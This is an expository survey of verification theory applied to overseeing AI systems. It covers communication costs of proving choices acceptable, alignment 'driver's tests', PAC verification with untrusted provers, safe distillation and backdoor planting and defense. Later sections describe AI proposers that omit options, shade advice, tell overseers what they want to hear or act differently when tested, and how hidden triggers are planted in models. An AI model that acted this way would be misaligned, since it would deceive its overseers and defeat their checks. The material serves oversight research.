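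Theorem 1 does not rule out other kinds of message that reveal less, and Segal's Example 1 gives one. One person faces three alternatives, x, y and z. The rule always accepts y and z, and accepts x if she likes it at least as much as y or at least as much as z. This rule is monotonic, and a budget set that contains y or z can verify x, but accepting such a set reveals a particular alternative that is no better than x. If she instead answers yes to the question "Is x at least as good as one of the others?", she proves that x is acceptable without revealing which one. An overseer who only wants to avoid the worst option can ask a question like this.

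To exclude such cases, Segal introduced a stronger condition, *intersection monotonicity*. Suppose a message of any kind has proved that x is acceptable. It usually leaves several preferences possible for each person. Her new budget set contains only the alternatives that rank no higher than x under every one of those preferences. The rule is intersection-monotonic if these sets, which may be quite small, always still prove that x is acceptable. Formally, suppose that the rule accepts x whenever each person's preferences come from some set R̃ᵢ. Then

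if ∩ L(x, Rᵢ) ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ) for every i, where the intersection runs over all Rᵢ in R̃ᵢ, then x ∈ F(R′)

By Theorem 2, the intersection-monotonic rules are exactly those for which every message that verifies an alternative reveals enough to construct budget sets that also verify it. The proof uses the recipe in the definition, which produces the largest budget sets that everyone would accept under every preference the message leaves open. If those sets fail to verify the alternative, no others can. They fail in Example 1, where the bare yes leaves open that she ranks the alternatives y, x, z or z, x, y, from best to worst. Neither y nor z ranks below x in both orders, so her budget set contains only x, and she would accept that set even if x were her worst alternative.

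Many familiar standards satisfy the stronger condition, including Pareto efficiency, approximate efficiency, stable matching and the requirement that nobody envies anyone else's share. Under each of them, an alternative is acceptable unless some person or group can object by proposing another that every member strictly prefers. An objection fails if even one member doesn't prefer the other alternative, so a proof can assign each possible objection to someone who would refuse to join it. That person's budget set lists the objections she has to refuse. This argument doesn't depend on incentives, so even if everyone were truthful, proving the choice acceptable would still require them to reveal budget sets.

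Sometimes the proposer doesn't need to announce the budget sets. If two managers require only that a new fraud filter leave neither of them worse off than the present one, each manager's budget set always contains just the present filter. The proposer names the new filter, and each manager says only whether it would leave them worse off. Economists call this a "proposed action" mechanism. It would suit an overseer well because the proposer only has to name the action. However, Segal notes in a footnote that such a mechanism can verify every acceptable alternative only under a much stronger condition, which none of the applications he considers meets.

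A single overseer who wants the best available action is also in this position, because her budget set always contains every alternative. She may still have to make a million comparisons to give a one-bit answer. Budget sets save work mainly by dividing these comparisons among people.

### Two managers and ten filters

Suppose a company has ten possible fraud filters, A to J. It currently uses A, and the proposer suggests B. B is acceptable if neither the head of fraud prevention nor the head of customer support would be worse off with B than with A, and if there is no filter that both would strictly prefer to B.

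Both managers compare B with A. The proposer splits the other eight filters between them, for example C to F for the head of fraud prevention and G to J for the head of customer support. Each checks that no filter on their list is better than B. If both accept, at least one manager doesn't prefer each filter to B, so there is no filter that both prefer to B. The head of fraud prevention may well prefer J to B, but she doesn't have to say so. If both prefer J to B, no split will work, because whoever gets J will reject B.

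There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to split eight filters between two people, so naming the split takes eight bits. A full ranking of ten filters is one of 3,628,800 possible orders and takes about 21.8 bits for each manager. If the message also has to name the proposal, the total rises to about 11.5 bits, because there are 2,816 possible messages. Each of the nine possible changes from A, including B, has 256 splits, and keeping A has 512, since the managers then have nine filters to split. The managers also make fewer comparisons. They make ten between them, whereas ranking all ten filters by comparing two at a time would take each manager at least 22 in the worst case.

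The split needs at least eight bits, however the message is designed. Suppose exactly one manager prefers each of the eight filters to B, and both managers rank A immediately below B. B is then the only acceptable choice. A manager will reject any list that contains a filter they prefer to B, so only one split works. There are 256 such patterns of preference, and each requires a different split, so all 256 messages are necessary.

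Segal's general formula for N people and X alternatives is

(X − 2) log₂ N + log₂ (N + X − 1) bits

The first term grows with the number of alternatives, so large decisions require long messages. If the two managers had to agree on one of the retry rule's 1,048,576 versions, the message would take about a million bits, although naming a version takes only 20. Budget sets still help, since two full rankings would take almost 39 million bits, but nobody can read a million-bit message and judge half a million versions.

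Segal shows that knowing roughly what each manager wants isn't enough to solve this problem. Suppose everyone knows that, other things being equal, one manager wants each of the 20 settings on and the other wants each of them off. The managers can still disagree in many ways about which ten settings to turn on, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten settings from 20. Verifying that a choice leaves neither manager worse off, and that they couldn't both improve on it, takes at least 184,755 bits. For the message to be short, the managers need to know something about how the settings interact, such as that each setting's value doesn't depend on the others.

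### When prices become as long as the preferences

The worst cases come from auctions in which people bid on combinations of items. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) studied how to allocate indivisible items among bidders so that the total value to them is as high as possible. Governments face this problem when they sell radio spectrum licences, because two neighbouring licences may be worth far more together than apart. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. Those prices may differ from bidder to bidder, and the price of a bundle need not be the sum of the prices of its items.

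With two bidders and L items, such a procedure must reveal a price for every bundle except the empty one, or 2ᴸ − 1 prices. That is 1,048,575 prices for 20 items and over a billion for 30. One bidder could announce the value of every bundle in the same number of messages and let the other choose the division, so revealing prices takes as much communication as fully revealing one bidder's preferences.

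The proof uses a carefully chosen pair of bidders. Suppose the first bidder values two licences at 3 and 4 separately and 10 together, and the second values each bundle at 10 minus the first bidder's value for the rest. The second bidder then values the licences at 6 and 7 separately and 10 together. Every division is worth 10 in total: 10 + 0, 3 + 7, 4 + 6 or 0 + 10. Any supporting prices must therefore match the first bidder's values exactly. If the price of the first licence were anything but 3 (with the empty bundle free), one of the bidders would reject the message or the prices would fail to prove that the division is best. The same construction works for any values the first bidder might have, as long as more items are never worth less, so each possible list of values needs its own list of prices.

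Settling for less than the best division doesn't much reduce the communication needed. Selling everything as one bundle to the higher of two bidders guarantees at least half of the highest possible total value. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that guarantees more than half needs at least as many bits of communication as there are ways to choose half the items. For 20 items, this is 184,756 bits, which a typist at 200 keystrokes a minute could enter in about two hours. For 40 items, it is about 138 billion, which they calculated would take 164 years of continuous typing. Computers could exchange that much data in a few minutes, but someone who knows the values would still have to supply them.

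These results hold when a bidder's values could be almost anything. If the values follow a formula with five unknown weights, five numbers describe them completely. Nisan and Segal examined several weaker kinds of preference structure, which reduce what bidders must reveal by vastly different amounts. The figures below are for two bidders and 20 items.

| Bidders' values | Numbers in a message that verifies the best division | Settling for less |
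|---|---|---|
| Any values, as long as more items are never worth less | 1,048,575 | Guaranteeing more than half the highest total takes at least 184,756 bits |
| Diminishing returns: an item adds less when the bidder already has more | At least 184,755 | 40 numbers guarantee half; guaranteeing more than 97.5 per cent takes at least 184,755 bits |
| Identical items: only the quantity matters | 20 | For a fixed accuracy, the bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of items |
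| Substitutes: a higher price for one item never makes a bidder drop another | 20 | Greater accuracy costs few extra bits |

Of the assumptions in the table, diminishing returns is the most disappointing. It rules out licences that are worth more together than separately, but exact verification is still infeasible for large auctions. An approximate answer, however, needs little communication. The seller offers the licences one at a time, each bidder announces how much the next one would add to the value of what he already has, and the higher announcement wins. This takes 40 numbers and guarantees at least half the highest possible total value.

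With N bidders, selling all the items as a single bundle guarantees only 1/N of the maximum total value, and simple procedures can improve on that if there are enough bidders relative to items. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions under which doing better than the single bundle even on average requires communicating exponentially many bits, though they did not claim that real bidders resemble these distributions.

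### Matching people to jobs

Choices in a convex economy are easy to verify because ten prices give the cost of every possible basket of ten goods. Stable matchings are easy to verify for a different reason. Suppose five firms hire from 20 workers, each worker can join one firm, and each firm cares about which group of workers it gets. A matching is stable if no worker would rather leave, and no firm could gain by hiring workers who would all rather join it, with or without dismissing current staff. There are 1,048,576 possible groups of workers, so describing one firm's full ranking of them would take about 19 million bits.

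The proof of stability doesn't need those rankings. A worker and a firm can form a new match only if both want to, so the proposer asks just one side of each pair to refuse. Either the worker confirms that she doesn't prefer the firm to her present job, or the proposer puts her on a list of workers available to the firm. Each firm then confirms that no group drawn from its list and its present staff would be better than the staff it has. With five firms and 20 workers there are 100 pairs, so specifying which side to ask takes at most 100 bits, and specifying the matching takes about 52 more. A firm may still find it laborious to compare groups, but it can do this privately.

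Segal also showed that this is close to the minimum, since verifying a stable matching takes roughly one bit for each firm-worker pair when there are many of both. In 2015, Yannai Gonczarowski, Noam Nisan, Rafail Ostrovsky and Will Rosenbaum extended this bound for one-to-one matching. They proved that with n people on each side, even randomised procedures that allow a small chance of error need a number of bits proportional to n², and that the same holds for finding a matching that is only approximately stable.

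Finding a stable matching requires little more communication than verifying one if each firm's preferences are substitutable, meaning that a firm never stops wanting a worker because another becomes unavailable. In a procedure called deferred acceptance, workers apply to firms in order of preference, and firms hold on to the best applicants so far and reject the rest. This takes at most about 2,000 bits in the example.

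Finding an acceptable choice can also be far harder than verifying it. Segal describes two managers who must pick a pair of workers from a staff of, say, 3,000. Each worker speaks one language. A thousand of the languages have two speakers each, and another thousand have one. The first manager knows who speaks what and wants a pair who share a language. The second has a private list of 2,001 workers and wants both members of the pair to be on it. A suitable pair always exists, because 2,001 people can't all speak different languages when there are only 2,000 languages. Naming a suitable pair takes 24 bits, and both managers can then confirm it immediately. But to find a pair by themselves, the managers must exchange a number of bits proportional to the size of the staff.

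### Can an AI system play the proposer?

None of these papers discusses AI, so it is an interpretation to treat the AI system as the proposer and the people it serves as the ones who accept or reject. This interpretation is attractive in the language example, where an AI that could guess a suitable pair would save the managers thousands of bits. However, some of the model's assumptions fit an AI system better than others.

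The assumption that the proposer knows everything matters least for false approvals, because unanimous acceptance proves that an alternative is acceptable no matter who wrote the message. Suppose an AI proposes filter B and wrongly believes that the head of customer support dislikes G. It puts G on his list and he rejects the message, so the company may lose a good filter, but it doesn't adopt a bad one. A dishonest AI could leave G off both lists, but anyone can check that every filter appears on one of them, and the overseer needs only a small trusted program to do so.

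For a fixed proposal and two managers, the AI hardly needs to know their preferences. The head of fraud prevention can use nine bits to say which of the other nine filters she prefers to B. If A is one of them, the proposal fails. Otherwise, the head of customer support confirms that he doesn't prefer A, or any filter she named, to B. A well-informed AI saves them some comparisons by splitting the list well. It saves much more when nobody has a good proposal yet.

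A more serious weakness is that the proof covers only the alternatives on the list. If the AI draws up the list of ten filters, it can leave out an eleventh that both managers would prefer, and their acceptance will prove only that B is a good choice among the ten. In Segal's model, everyone knows the full set of alternatives from the start. An overseer would therefore have to get the list from a source other than the AI, or have some way to add to it.

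People must also understand what they are comparing. Segal assumes that nobody's preferences depend on what anybody else knows. This assumption fails if the AI has read an old incident log that contains a reason to reject B. Both managers may sincerely accept B as described and get something that neither wants. Budget sets may also fail to combine facts that different people hold. In an example from Segal's survey chapter, two people each privately see the result of a different coin toss. An asset pays 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. Whichever side each person sees, they think the chance of a match is one half, so both are content to trade at a price of one half, and neither learns anything from the price. If they told each other what they saw, they would know what the asset was worth.

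Ronald Fadel and Segal dropped the assumption that people answer sincerely, and studied a case that resembles an AI system more closely than the all-knowing proposer does. As Segal summarises it, an expert has private knowledge and her own aims, and a manager has a private goal. In the procedure that needs less communication, the manager states his goal and the expert says how to achieve it. But once the expert knows the goal, she can shade her advice towards the result she wants. If the manager keeps his goal secret, she has no reason to lie, but she has to tell him nearly everything she knows, which can take exponentially more communication. An overseer who tells an AI what she wants and asks for a plan is using the first procedure.

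Self-interested people can sometimes make an acceptable choice with little communication if they know one another's preferences, because they can catch each other's lies. *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010) presents a two-stage procedure for such groups that works for standards such as efficiency and stability. However the N participants play, they announce at most five alternatives plus 4N log₂ N bits. The bits come to eight for two people and about 2,660 for 100. In one of Segal's earlier designs, everyone first names an alternative, which goes ahead if they all agree. They have to reveal more in a second stage only if they disagree, and in equilibrium they agree. This could work for department heads who have argued about fraud filters for years, but it is unlikely to work for an overseer who doesn't know what the other party wants.

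Finally, the people must know their own preferences, or be able to work them out. Segal notes in his survey chapter that some one-bit questions may be easier to answer than others. For example, it may be easier to say whether an object is worth more or less than 1.5 to you than whether its value is an odd or an even number. Verifying a stable matching requires at least one side of every possible pair to evaluate the other, so the 100 pairs in the example require at least 100 evaluations, however well the proposer guesses. An AI can choose easier questions and avoid unnecessary ones, but somebody still has to make these evaluations.

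An overseer might decide that verification isn't worth this much communication. Segal shows that an unverified choice can be right almost every time. To put numbers on his example, suppose the retry rule has 40 on-or-off settings, which gives about a trillion versions. Each of the two managers has about a one in 17 million chance of being satisfied with any given version, independently of the other manager and the other versions. Each will be satisfied with about 65,000 versions, but the chance that any version satisfies both is only about 0.4 per cent. One manager can use 40 bits to name a version she likes, and in 99.6 per cent of cases no other version would satisfy more people. Proving that none would, even half the time, would take more than 94,000 bits with budget sets.

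Segal suggests this may be why firms let managers make decisions without consulting prices. It works because the manager's choice is right for almost every likely combination of preferences, and because she picks a version that she herself likes. If an AI picked the version for its own reasons, it could easily choose one that satisfied neither manager, because nearly all of the trillion versions satisfy neither.

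## Testing an AI system with a limited number of questions

A company could question the AI that will choose a retry rule to check whether the AI's goals roughly match its managers' goals, instead of asking the managers about every version of the rule. Driving examiners similarly watch a learner for less than an hour, then let her drive for decades, mostly on roads where they have never seen her drive.

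Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest such "driver's test" for an AI agent. They describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and a reward function gives each state a number. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from a given starting point, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the reward function expresses what the overseer wants. A policy π is then ε-aligned with her if, from every state s, its value V^π(s) comes within ε of the best possible value V*(s):

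V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the agent must always take the best available action. A larger ε allows actions that are good enough. The test is the smallest set of questions T for which

Pr(π passes T) ≤ δ_fp if π is not ε-aligned

Pr(π fails T) ≤ δ_fn if π is ε-aligned

δ_fp limits the rate of false approvals (false positives), and δ_fn limits the rate of false rejections (false negatives). The same questions must work for every agent the overseer might face, so she can write the test once and reuse it.

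If an overseer can only watch what an agent does, no finite test can eliminate the chance of false approval. Brown and colleagues prove this with an agent that acts at random and might, by luck, choose well every time the overseer looks. For example, an agent that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of behaving well in all of 100 observations. The overseer would need 299 observations to reduce that chance below 5 per cent, and about three million if the agent misbehaved one time in a million.

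### Turning answers into constraints

A short test is possible if two assumptions hold. First, the overseer and the agent both value outcomes by a weighted sum of the same known features, though their weights may differ. Second, the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best by its own weights.

Suppose an agent will choose one of four fraud filters, and the overseer thinks that wrongly declining an honest purchase is as bad as letting through $100 of fraud.

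| Filter | Fraud stopped per year | Honest purchases declined | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| Mild | $2 million | 5,000 | $1.5 million |
| Strict | $3 million | 20,000 | $1 million |
| Extreme | $3.2 million | 60,000 | −$2.8 million |

She wants the mild filter. Suppose the agent puts weight u on each million dollars of fraud stopped and weight v on each thousand purchases declined. If it prefers the mild filter to none, then 2u + 5v > 0. If it prefers the mild filter to the strict one, then 2u + 5v > 3u + 20v, or u + 15v < 0. On a graph of u against v, each answer rules out everything on one side of a straight line through the origin. Together they leave a wedge in which u is positive and a declined purchase is as bad as between $67 and $400 of fraud. Every agent in the wedge chooses the mild filter. Asking about the extreme filter would add nothing,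 because these agents already prefer the mild one to it if a declined purchase is worse than $22 of fraud.

The inequalities must be strict. An agent with both weights at zero is indifferent among all four filters, so it might pick the mild one during the test and the extreme one later.

The method extends to agents that take many steps. Each action leads to an expected total of each feature over time, with later amounts again counting for less. If w is the agent's list of weights and Φ(a) and Φ(b) are the totals that follow from a good action a and a bad action b, the agent must satisfy w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0 for every such pair in every state. A standard calculation removes the redundant inequalities, often leaving very few. In one of Brown and colleagues' small grid worlds, an agent crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each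 square of water. Two comparisons between routes are enough to verify any rational agent there.

The overseer could also ask the agent for its weights, which takes one question. Or she could ask for its reward in as many suitably chosen states as there are features, then solve for the weights. All of these versions rely on truthful answers, so an agent that gives the answers the overseer wants to hear can pass without sharing any of her values.

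Even a truthful agent may pass the test while disagreeing with the overseer. For example, an agent that considers a declined purchase as bad as $300 of fraud is inside the wedge. Suppose the company later acquires a fifth filter, which stops $2.6 million of fraud and declines 8,000 purchases. The overseer values this filter at $1.8 million and would switch to it. The agent values it at only $200,000 and would keep the mild filter, which it values at $500,000. The test verified the agent's choice among the original four filters, so the overseer must ask another question when the fifth is added.

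### Two questions for every environment

Brown and colleagues also proved that a two-question test can cover infinitely many environments, provided the environments share the same states and the same reward function for the overseer. The available actions and their consequences can differ between environments.

The proof tests the agent with gambles. It first rescales the overseer's rewards so that her worst state scores 0 and her best scores 1. If another state scores 0.6, the tester builds an artificial world in which the agent can either stay in that state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.55 and to the worst otherwise. In a second world, the probability is 0.65. An agent that shares the overseer's values will stay in the first world's version of the state and gamble in the second's. If the agent does both, its own rescaled reward for the state lies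 between 0.55 and 0.65. Each world offers such a gamble in every state except the best and the worst, so the agent's two policies bound all its rewards at once.

The margin on each side, 0.05 here, has to be ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a margin of 0.05 guarantees that the agent loses at most 1 point out of a possible 10 in any environment. The proof shows that every agent that passes is aligned to within ε, but not that every agent aligned to within ε passes. An agent fails if its reward for a single state lies just outside the margin, although it might never lose the overseer more than ε.

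Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown that the number of such questions needed to learn another agent's rewards grows with the logarithm of the number of states. This test needs only two questions, but each asks for a complete policy. If the states were the 1,048,576 versions of the retry rule, the two answers would contain about 2.1 million separate choices, and therefore a great many bits of information.

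Its other conditions are also demanding. The overseer must know her own reward for every state and be able to build any world and observe the agent's whole policy in it. The agent must pursue a single reward function, which is doubtful for language models because their stated preferences are often inconsistent. The agent must also behave in the artificial worlds as it would in real ones.

The 2021 experiments were small. In the grid worlds, tests that asked for weights or for comparisons of routes classified every agent correctly, as the theory predicts, while tests that only observed actions wrongly approved some agents. A second set of experiments used a driving simulator, where the test-writer had no formula for the overseer's values and had to infer them from her choices between pairs of drives. When a program with a known reward function played the overseer, the best tests were 100 per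 cent accurate, and one of these needed only six questions, selected from 100 of the program's answers. In a first pilot with human choices, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The agents in the simulator followed reward functions that the researchers had written down, so the experiments don't show how well the tests would work on a system with unknown or inconsistent aims.

Later work has questioned whether agents behave the same way during tests as they do elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that if an agent can pick up any signal that a test is under way, and can follow one policy in tests and another elsewhere, then no finite set of tests can distinguish it from an agent that behaves well everywhere, because the two produce identical evidence. This holds whether the agent is deliberately hiding something or has merely overfitted to the style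 of test questions. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests can still find failures and measure how often an agent complies under test conditions.

### Checking a trained model with an untrusted prover

An overseer may not need to know a system's values if she can check that its decisions are usually right. Suppose a company buys a model that labels purchases as fraudulent or honest, and the supplier trained it on far more data than the company has. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether such a buyer can verify the model with less data than it would need to train one, if the supplier helps but may be lying.

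They used a standard account of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees randomly drawn examples with their correct labels and has to find a rule that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate L(h) of the chosen rule h is within ε of the lowest error rate L(H) that any rule in an agreed class H achieves:

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

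The learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that flag every purchase above some amount can label a single purchase either way, but none flags the smaller of two purchases and clears the larger, so d is 1. Richer classes have much larger dimensions.

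In PAC verification, the prover gives the verifier an interactive proof that a rule meets this standard, and the chances of a false approval and of a false rejection are each at most δ. If the verifier already knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, she only has to test the proposed rule on a few random examples, and the number she needs doesn't depend on d. For instance, a rule that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of labelling all of 59 random examples correctly, whereas a perfect rule always will.

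Without that knowledge, she will have difficulty verifying that a proposed model is the best available. Suppose the model is wrong 15 per cent of the time. She can measure this with a modest sample, but whether it is a good result depends on how hard the problem is. To know that it is good, she needs evidence that every other rule in the class also does badly.

For some classes, the prover can supply this evidence as a certificate. Suppose that 15 per cent of all purchases are frauds below $50 and another 15 per cent are honest purchases above $50. A rule that flags everything above a single threshold must get at least one of these groups entirely wrong, because any threshold low enough to catch one of the small frauds also flags all the honest purchases above $50. Every threshold therefore has an error rate of at least 15 per cent. A threshold of exactly $50 gets both groups wrong, for an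 error rate of 30 per cent, and the certificate proves that this is at most twice the lowest possible rate. The buyer only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extended this to rules made of d separate thresholds, for which the prover supplies d such certificates. Learning a good rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, but the verifier can check all the certificates with roughly √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is a million, she needs roughly a thousand examples instead of roughly a million. She needs fewer because testing a stated claim about frequencies takes less data than discovering the frequencies. For example, if the prover claims that errors are spread evenly over a million regions but they are concentrated in a few, she will notice after around a thousand draws that too many of her examples fall in the same region.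 Without the prover's claims, she would need nearly as many examples to estimate how well the best rule in the class performs as to learn a good rule.

This guarantee is weaker than the usual PAC learning guarantee, since the accepted rule may have an error rate of up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. But the researchers showed that learning to this looser standard without a prover still takes nearly d examples, so the saving comes from the prover.

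A verifier can sometimes also manage with random examples, which are easier to get than labels for cases she chooses. Some rules are very hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn by choosing cases and asking for their labels. Fourier-sparse functions are one example. They combine a small number of parity checks, each of which tests whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are switched on. In the protocol of Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, the verifier has only random examples and asks the prover to label the other cases she needs. She arranges her requests so that she already knows some of the answers from her own examples, and the prover can't tell which ones. A prover who lies often enough to matter will therefore probably get caught. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

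Both savings are limited. The same researchers constructed classes for which a verifier needs about as many random examples as a learner, whatever the prover knows. In these classes, each rule wrongly clears exactly half of the possible cases, and the best rule is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest cases, so the verifier has to find out for herself which cases are rare. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) then proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that, without assumptions about how well the best rule performs, verification takes at least on the order of √d random examples for any class of dimension d. The saving in the thresholds example is therefore about the largest possible saving in random examples.

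A verifier that uses many unlabelled cases can need far fewer labelled ones than a learner would. This may be the most useful result for overseers, because an agent's past proposals are easy to collect, while labelling each one may take a reviewer an hour.

### Safe distillation

PAC verification limits how often a model errs, but a buyer may care much more about a single disastrous error. The safe distillation theorem addresses such errors. Distillation means training a fast model to copy the behaviour of a slow system that people trust, such as a panel of experts. In the theorem's setting, a powerful and possibly hostile AI supplies the copy.

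The panel's yes-or-no verdict on an n-bit input x is g(x), and the copy's verdict is f(x). Both functions belong to a known class G of functions that can be evaluated quickly and described in n² bits. On one input, x*, a wrong answer would be catastrophic. This input is drawn uniformly at random. The overseer doesn't know it, but the AI may know it and build f to fail there. Before deployment, she can ask for the panel's verdicts, examine f and question the AI. After deployment, she can no longer consult the panel and must decide whether to flag each input as it arrives. She wins if she flags x* whenever f gets it wrong. If f is a perfect copy and the AI is honest throughout, she must also flag no more than 1 per cent of inputs. The theorem is that, for large enough n, she can win with a probability above 98 per cent in polynomial time.

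She starts by drawing n³ random inputs and obtaining the panel's verdict on each. Let B be the set of functions in G that match all these verdicts. A function that disagrees with the panel on at least 1/n of all inputs survives this with a probability of at most

(1 − 1/n)^(n³) ≈ e^(−n²)

G contains at most 2^(n²) functions, so the probability that B includes any that aren't close to g is at most about (2/e)^(n²). When n is 100, this is less than one in 10^1,300. Everything in B is therefore almost certainly close to g, although the overseer can't list its members.

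Next, she asks the AI how many functions B contains and demands an interactive proof of the answer. Such a proof exists because of the theorem IP = PSPACE, by which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim that a computer could settle using a polynomial amount of memory. The claim about B's size qualifies because a program could count the functions one by one, which would take a very long time but little memory.

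Once the copy is in use, she asks the AI, for each new input x, whether more than 99 per cent of the functions in B agree with f on x. If the AI answers yes, it has to prove it. She flags the input if the AI answers no, fails to give a valid proof or has ever broken the rules of the procedure.

Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser's method keeps this proof short. When B is large, the overseer sorts all the functions in G at random into bins and picks one bin. She uses a tenth as many bins as B has members, which is why she needed the proof of B's size. She then asks the AI for a function from that bin that matches all the panel's verdicts and agrees with f on x, and checks the answer herself. If 99 per cent of B agrees with f on x, the bin holds about ten such functions on average. If less than 1 per cent does, the bin holds fewer than 0.1 on average, so the AI will fail at least nine times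 in ten. Repeating this a few times lets her distinguish the two cases.

The flagging rule works because nearly all of B agrees with the panel on nearly all inputs, and x* is a random input. If f is wrong on x*, it almost certainly disagrees with at least 99 per cent of B, and the AI cannot prove otherwise.

All of this depends on the adversary not choosing x*. Suppose the panel rejects transfers to one account under investigation, and none of the n³ random inputs involves that account. Most of the functions in B may lack this rule. A copy that approves these transfers would then agree with most of B, and the overseer could let them through. A random x* would hardly ever involve that account, but a thief would deliberately choose one that does.

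The AI must also keep supplying proofs for as long as the copy is in use. If it stops, the overseer flags everything, which is safe but useless. The theorem also assumes the AI has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Even when n is only 100, there may be 2^10,000 functions to count, and nobody knows a practical way to count them in general.

The panel's work would be enormous too. The proof shows that B is too divided on at most a fraction 100/n of inputs, so keeping unnecessary flags to 1 per cent requires n to be at least 10,000, which means a trillion verdicts. A tighter calculation would reduce the number of verdicts, but it would still grow with the length of the description of g. The theorem establishes that proofs from an untrusted AI could in principle protect against a rare failure, but leaves open whether such proofs would be practical.

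### Hidden triggers

Research on backdoors shows that the overseer's job is much harder without those proofs. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on some past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any application with a tiny, specific change, such as altered last digits in the loan amount, and it tells applicants what to change for a fee.

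Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a firm that trains a classifier can add a backdoor to it so that nobody who only submits inputs can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. For two simple training methods, they proved that even someone with the full model and its training data could not feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. The second result doesn't automatically extend to the way companies train large language models, but the first is enough to show that an overseer can't rely on questions alone.

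The bank has some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. It can add random noise to each application before giving it to the model, which may destroy the trigger, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an overseer can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect by using what she knows about the correct answers. Suppose she knows that they follow a linear rule g with no constant term. Then g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for any r. In a suitable number system, she can choose r at random so that x + r and r each look like random inputs, and give the model those two inputs instead of x, so it never receives the trigger in x. Few of the judgements that people want from an AI have such a simple structure.

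An overseer could also wait for a suspicious input and check whether the model is misbehaving on it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formalizes this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker produces a function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must determine which.

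The trigger must be random here too. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, he could choose a function that was already odd at x* and produce f* by moving the oddity elsewhere. The defender would see the same thing in both cases and could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can do well if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is again the VC dimension. She takes random examples of the function's behaviour, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. She repeats this with fresh examples and goes with the majority result. The backdoor affects so few inputs that it seldom shows up in her examples, so the new functions tend to behave like the original. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects at most one input in a billion, her chance of error is provably below about 15 in a million.

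For some classes of functions, examining the function itself is much faster. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives an output at the end of a branch. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 branches and a backdoor may affect at most one input in a trillion. If a is the number of tests the original tree applies to x* and b is the number the altered tree applies, the two trees differ on every input that gets the same results as x* on all those tests. Such inputs make up at least 1 in 2^(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40, and one of the trees must apply at least 20 tests to x*. A random input reaches a branch that long less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The defender can therefore count the tests the tree applies to an input and reject the input if there are 20 or more.

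Limited computation prevents the defender from protecting larger classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues proved that she can defend any class that is efficiently learnable, but not the class of all functions that small circuits can compute. For that class, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble the function's code so thoroughly that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than chance. This holds even when the inputs are uniformly random and she can read the whole code. The safe distillation theorem covers this class, so the unlimited computing power behind the AI's proofs makes up for the defender's limited computation.

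Attackers also face limits. Many plant a backdoor by slipping mislabelled examples into a model's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model then has to learn the trigger from those examples. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Otherwise, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. However, the defender needs full access to the model and enough examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be hard to find before it does any damage. The argument also doesn't apply to backdoors written directly into the model's parameters.

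### From a tested agent to a particular action

If an engineer at Stripe draws 2,995 programming tasks at random, gives them to an agent and finds nothing unacceptable in its work, she can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's failure rate on similar tasks is below 0.1 per cent. But the company accepts over 1,300 changes from its agents each week. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, more than one of those changes would be unacceptable on average, and she could not use the test result to identify which.

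The change she is reviewing may also differ from the ones in the test. A customer or an attacker may have chosen the request, or the agent may have drafted many versions and submitted the most persuasive one, so she can't treat the change as a random draw. If someone has updated the model or given it access to new systems since the test, her sample came from an earlier version of the agent.

Good values don't guarantee a good action either. Brown and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its actions will lead to, so an agent that never read the old incident log could pass all their tests and still propose the retry rule that charges customers twice.

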